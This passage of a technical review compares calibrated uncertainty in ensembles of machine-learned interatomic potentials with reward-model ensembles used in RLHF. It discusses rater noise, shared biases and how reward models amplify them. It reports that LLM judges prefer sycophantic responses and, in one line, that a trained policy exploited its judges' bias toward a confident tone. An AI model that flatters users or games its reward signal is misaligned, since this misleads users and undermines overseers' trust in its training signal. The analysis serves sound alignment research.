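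Such close agreement requires identical settings. For erbium in the diamond structure, the energy curve can have two minima at very different volumes. Which one is lower depends on the smearing, a numerical setting that spreads electrons over nearby energy levels. Bosoni and colleagues also stress that they tested precision, meaning agreement between programs, and did not test accuracy against experiment.

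The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors from *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) for plain DFT with PBE and for a potential trained on PBE labels. Nearly all the reference values were measured. The atomization energy is the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms, and the cohesive energy is the same quantity for a solid. The lattice constant is the repeat distance of a crystal, and the bulk modulus is its resistance to compression.

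| Property | DFT with PBE | Potential trained on PBE |
|---|---|---|
| Atomization energy (eV per atom) | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Cohesive energy (eV per atom) | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Lattice constant (Å) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 16.5 | 18.4 |

For lattice constants, the potential is as accurate as the DFT calculations it was trained on, so nearly all of its error comes from the labels. A committee of such potentials could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong by 0.08 Å. In a crystal with a lattice constant of 5 Å, that is a volume error of about 5%, about fifty times the usual difference between the two DFT programs.

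The model gap is also large for energies, where the potential's errors are about twice those of DFT. Kellner and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which are mostly slightly disturbed solids, whereas these two energies involve isolated atoms.

### A committee trained on different functionals

Kellner and colleagues built a committee whose disagreement reflects the choice of functional. They trained five potentials with the same architecture on labels from PBE, PBEsol, PBE+U, r²SCAN and r²SCAN-D3. The last adds a correction for dispersion, the weak attraction between atoms that are not bonded to each other. The potentials form the basis of PET-UAFD, named after their architecture (the point edge transformer) and the "uncertainty-aware functional distribution" that combines them.

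If potential $i$ predicts $V_i$ for some property, the combined prediction is

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i V_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i=1.$$

The weights follow a normal distribution with mean $\mathbf w_0$ and covariance matrix $K$, so each property has a mean prediction $\bar y$ and a variance $\sigma^2=\mathbf V^{\top}K\,\mathbf V$, where $\mathbf V$ lists the five potentials' predictions. Kellner and colleagues chose $\mathbf w_0$ and $K$ by minimising essentially the same quantity that Kellner and Ceriotti had used to train shallow ensembles. However, they measured each error against a reference value from outside the potentials' training labels. These reference values were atomization energies for 222 molecules, and cohesive energies, lattice constants and bulk moduli for 44 solids.

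The spread of an ordinary committee shows how much its members' fits to one set of labels differ. PET-UAFD's spread also includes differences between functionals, and the calibration scales it to the total error against experiment. The best combination was close to the r²SCAN-D3 potential alone, which received a weight of 1.01. Its typical lattice error was 0.03 Å.

To test the uncertainties, Kellner and colleagues repeatedly fitted the distribution to four fifths of the data and predicted the rest. The uncertainties matched the errors well for three of the four properties. For the fourth, cohesive energy, the smallest uncertainties were too small by about a factor of two.

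Liquids were the harder test because the calibration had used only molecules and solids, and the density of a liquid is an average over a long simulation of moving atoms. Kellner and colleagues simulated 21 liquids with about 500 atoms each, some at several temperatures, and compared the densities with measured ones.

| Liquid | Measured density (g/cm³) | Predicted density | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
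| Sodium, 378 K | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.032 |
| Copper | 7.97 | 8.175 | 0.296 |
| Chromium | 6.27 | 4.831 | 1.638 |
| Gallium arsenide | 5.71 | 4.964 | 0.240 |

The predictions were about as accurate as those of the best single potential. Of the 25 published densities, 12 lie within one stated uncertainty of the measured value and 24 within two. Normally distributed errors would give about 17 and 24. The uncertainties are therefore roughly right, though slightly too small, and they are correctly larger for a liquid that is hard to predict, such as chromium, than for an easier one, such as sodium.

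The density of liquid gallium arsenide is the exception, with an error of about three times the stated uncertainty. The five underlying potentials predicted densities between 4.54 and 5.21, all below the measured 5.71. Using different functionals turned part of the old shared error into disagreement, but the functionals still share some errors.

The formula cannot correct this. Since the weights always add up to 1, five potentials that predict the same value give that value for every choice of weights, and the variance is zero whatever $K$ is. Calibration can only scale disagreement that already exists. Kellner and colleagues met this problem during fitting and removed the bulk moduli of carbon and vanadium, the cohesive energy of calcium and the lithium molecule Li₂, because the potentials agreed too closely for the size of their error. This made the fit more robust but also removed the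 kind of case in which a committee fails, so the results on the remaining data probably overstate slightly how well the committee works.

The committee could be more varied. Kellner and colleagues relied on existing databases, so all five functionals are related to PBE. Every potential also started from the same pretrained network and excludes atoms beyond 4.5 Å, a cutoff so short that solid noble gases do not form.

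The full method takes about 25 times as much computation as one potential, because each of the five weighted combinations needs its own simulation and each simulation evaluates all five potentials. A faster version, PET-EXP, uses one shared network with a separate head for each functional. It runs a single simulation, then adjusts its averages to estimate what the other combinations would have given. For the arrangement of atoms in liquid gallium, its error estimates nearly matched those of the full method.

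### Noise, divided opinion and shared bias

The labels used to train reward models are much less repeatable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

Some disagreement among raters is random, as when a tired rater overlooks a mistake that another would have caught. With enough labels these errors average out, as they largely did when Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random. But raters may also disagree because they want different things, such as a brief answer or a thorough one. In that case, collecting more labels gives a more precise measure of how raters are divided but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

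A bias that raters share, such as a slight preference for longer responses, makes them agree more often and makes the labels look more reliable. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that they are free of a shared bias, and the same is true of reward models.

### From preference data into reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five such biases in people, preference data and reward models. The features were length, list format, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

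The four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama networks with 2 to 27 billion parameters, were all trained on the same preference data. Their scores conflicted with the human majority's preference in 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. For vagueness and jargon the rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. For lists it was about 15%, because people in this test mostly preferred lists too.

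Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the controlled pairs, by contrast, the five features on average correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify weak patterns in the data.

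Some of the apparent amplification may come from the test itself, because their measures count only which version wins and ignore by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a lead of just 0.18 points. If a reward model had learned exactly this bonus for jargon, the bonus would have little effect on an ordinary comparison. But the model would choose the jargon version in nearly every pair that was otherwise equal, as the controlled pairs are designed to be.

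Even a small bonus for jargon matters when training a policy, because jargon is easy to add and the policy can earn the bonus on every prompt. The annotators may have wanted expertise, which jargon often accompanies in real responses, rather than jargon itself.

Replacing human raters with language models introduces other biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The study did not cover bias toward a confident tone, which Rentschler and Roberts' policy exploited in its judges.

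A developer can test for these five features only because someone thought of them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose features that a reward model might favour. It checks each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the reward rises in the first case and falls in the second. For one reward model built on Llama 3, 48% of the best version's proposals passed, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o without special training. The test identifies features the reward model favours, but deciding which of them have nothing to do with quality still takes a judgement from outside the reward model.

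### What the spread reflects when labels are noisy

Noisy or divided labels can make reward models disagree even when none of them has learned anything false. Suppose each member of an ensemble sees its own $n$ judgements of some kind of comparison, and a share $p$ of all raters prefers one side. The members' estimates of $p$ then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If each member has 25 judgements, the spread is 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided and 6 points when 90% of raters agree. The spread is larger in the divided case even though the average prediction of 50% is correct. With 2,500 judgements each, the spread falls to 1 point or less, but opinion is as divided as before. This disagreement reflects how few labels the members had, and penalizing it would lower the scores of responses merely because people are divided over them.

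Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, compared ten reward models that they describe as identically trained, with the same settings and the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of the models' scores for the preferred response was mostly between 3 and 14. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, and under the Bradley–Terry model a two-point lead raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%.

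Banerjee and Gopalan attribute the disagreement among their ten models to limited data and the randomness of training. They did not test whether people were divided over these responses. The ten models were ten linear heads on one frozen network. Heads of this kind should agree on the training pairs once fully trained, so much of their spread may be left over from their random starting weights. Offsets between the heads probably inflated the variances too, although the heads also disagreed about the difference between preferred and rejected responses.

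They used this spread to make training more cautious. Where the heads disagreed, they increased the penalty for moving the policy, a small GPT-2 model, away from its starting point. They trained 40 policies this way and compared them with policies from ordinary training, using a larger reward model to score them.

| Policy | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
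| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Cautious training | 0.22 | 0.012 |

In Banerjee and Gopalan's experiment, the cautious policies' scores varied less than those of the ordinary policies, but their average gain was only a fifth as large. If the scores are normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies would fall below the initial policy's average, compared with about 27% of the ordinary ones. Banerjee and Gopalan present the cautious policies as safer because of the smaller variance, but here it does not mean a smaller risk of making the policy worse.

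Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, presented in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the other response's score from the score of the response the annotator preferred, and took the mean and standard deviation of this difference across the ten models. The mean was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the other response higher even though they had been trained on the annotator's label.

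Many of these labels were probably wrong. On separate validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean lead, but only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. For pairs with a mean lead near zero, GPT-4 agreed about half the time. Reversing the labels on the 20% of training pairs with the lowest mean lead made those pairs more useful for training.

The mean, not the standard deviation, identified the doubtful labels. The standard deviation was lowest where the models scored both responses about equally, and rose towards both ends of the range. The last column of this table gives predicted preferences for three published examples, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

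| Type of pair | Mean lead | Standard deviation | Predicted preference, within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably mislabelled | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Ambiguous | 0.00 | 0.22 | 45% to 56% |
| Clear | 9.16 | 0.99 | above 99.9% |

The ambiguous pair has the least disagreement in points but by far the most in predicted preferences. A penalty on the spread of raw scores could therefore be largest for comparisons where every member predicts the same outcome with near certainty.

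Correcting labels by the models' vote can also introduce errors. If most raters shared a bias, the ten models will have learned it, and their vote will override the labels of the few annotators who didn't share it. Labels from a minority with different preferences also look like mistakes, and reversing them removes real preferences from the data.

### Different raters and outside anchors

PET-UAFD combines members trained on labels with different errors, and uses measured values to show how large those errors are. Developers could try the same with reward models by training one on specialists' judgements and another on ordinary users', or by giving groups of raters different instructions, such as to judge only accuracy or to ignore length. They could then use responses whose quality they can check to set the models' weights and scale the combined uncertainty.

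Parts of this already exist. The image reward models that Yuan and colleagues combined were trained on different people's preferences and had partly opposite biases, although nobody designed them that way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests reward models on 16,038 preference labels from a large and varied crowd. It separately tests whether they recognise correct answers among many produced by a language model. Using many raters reduces the influence of any individual, but it doesn't remove a taste that most of them share. The correctness test doesn't depend on taste, so it is the better reference wherever it applies.

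How useful such an ensemble is would depend on how much the raters' errors differ. If specialists and ordinary users both favor longer responses, their reward models will agree in favoring them, just as all five functionals underestimated the density of gallium arsenide. Instructions that target a known bias seem more promising than recruiting different people and hoping that their biases differ.

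Answers can be checked mainly in mathematics, programming and factual questions, so developers would have to assume that a calibration made on these also holds for advice or essays. The extension of PET-UAFD from solids to liquids required a similar assumption, but it could be checked against measured densities. Essays have no equivalent measurement. The assumption about advice and essays is also doubtful, because the two judges that Afrin and Shihab compared agreed moderately on school mathematics but not on open-ended prompts.

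Measured values can be wrong too. Published densities for liquid vanadium differ by 0.2 g/cm³, which is nearly as large as PET-UAFD's error for that density. Physicists who find such a difference assume that at least one measurement is off, and they can look for the fault or measure again, because a property such as a lattice constant has one true value at a given temperature and pressure. But two groups of raters may still prefer different responses after correcting all their mistakes, and no further measurement would show that one group was wrong.

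The spread between the groups' reward models would then measure how much their preferences differ, and penalising it can favour a response that neither group likes best. In an invented example, one group gives a long response 2 points and a short one 0, the other group does the reverse, and both give a bland response 0.9. The long and short responses each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score is the mean minus the standard deviation, both drop to 0 and the bland response wins with 0.9. Weighting the groups doesn't avoid the problem, because it means deciding whose preferences count for more.

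The lack of an agreed standard affects attempts to correct known biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the worse response displayed one of the five features. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen the flattering version less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose it even less. This made them worse at matching human preferences on sycophancy, but someone who wants honest answers could call the same change an improvement.
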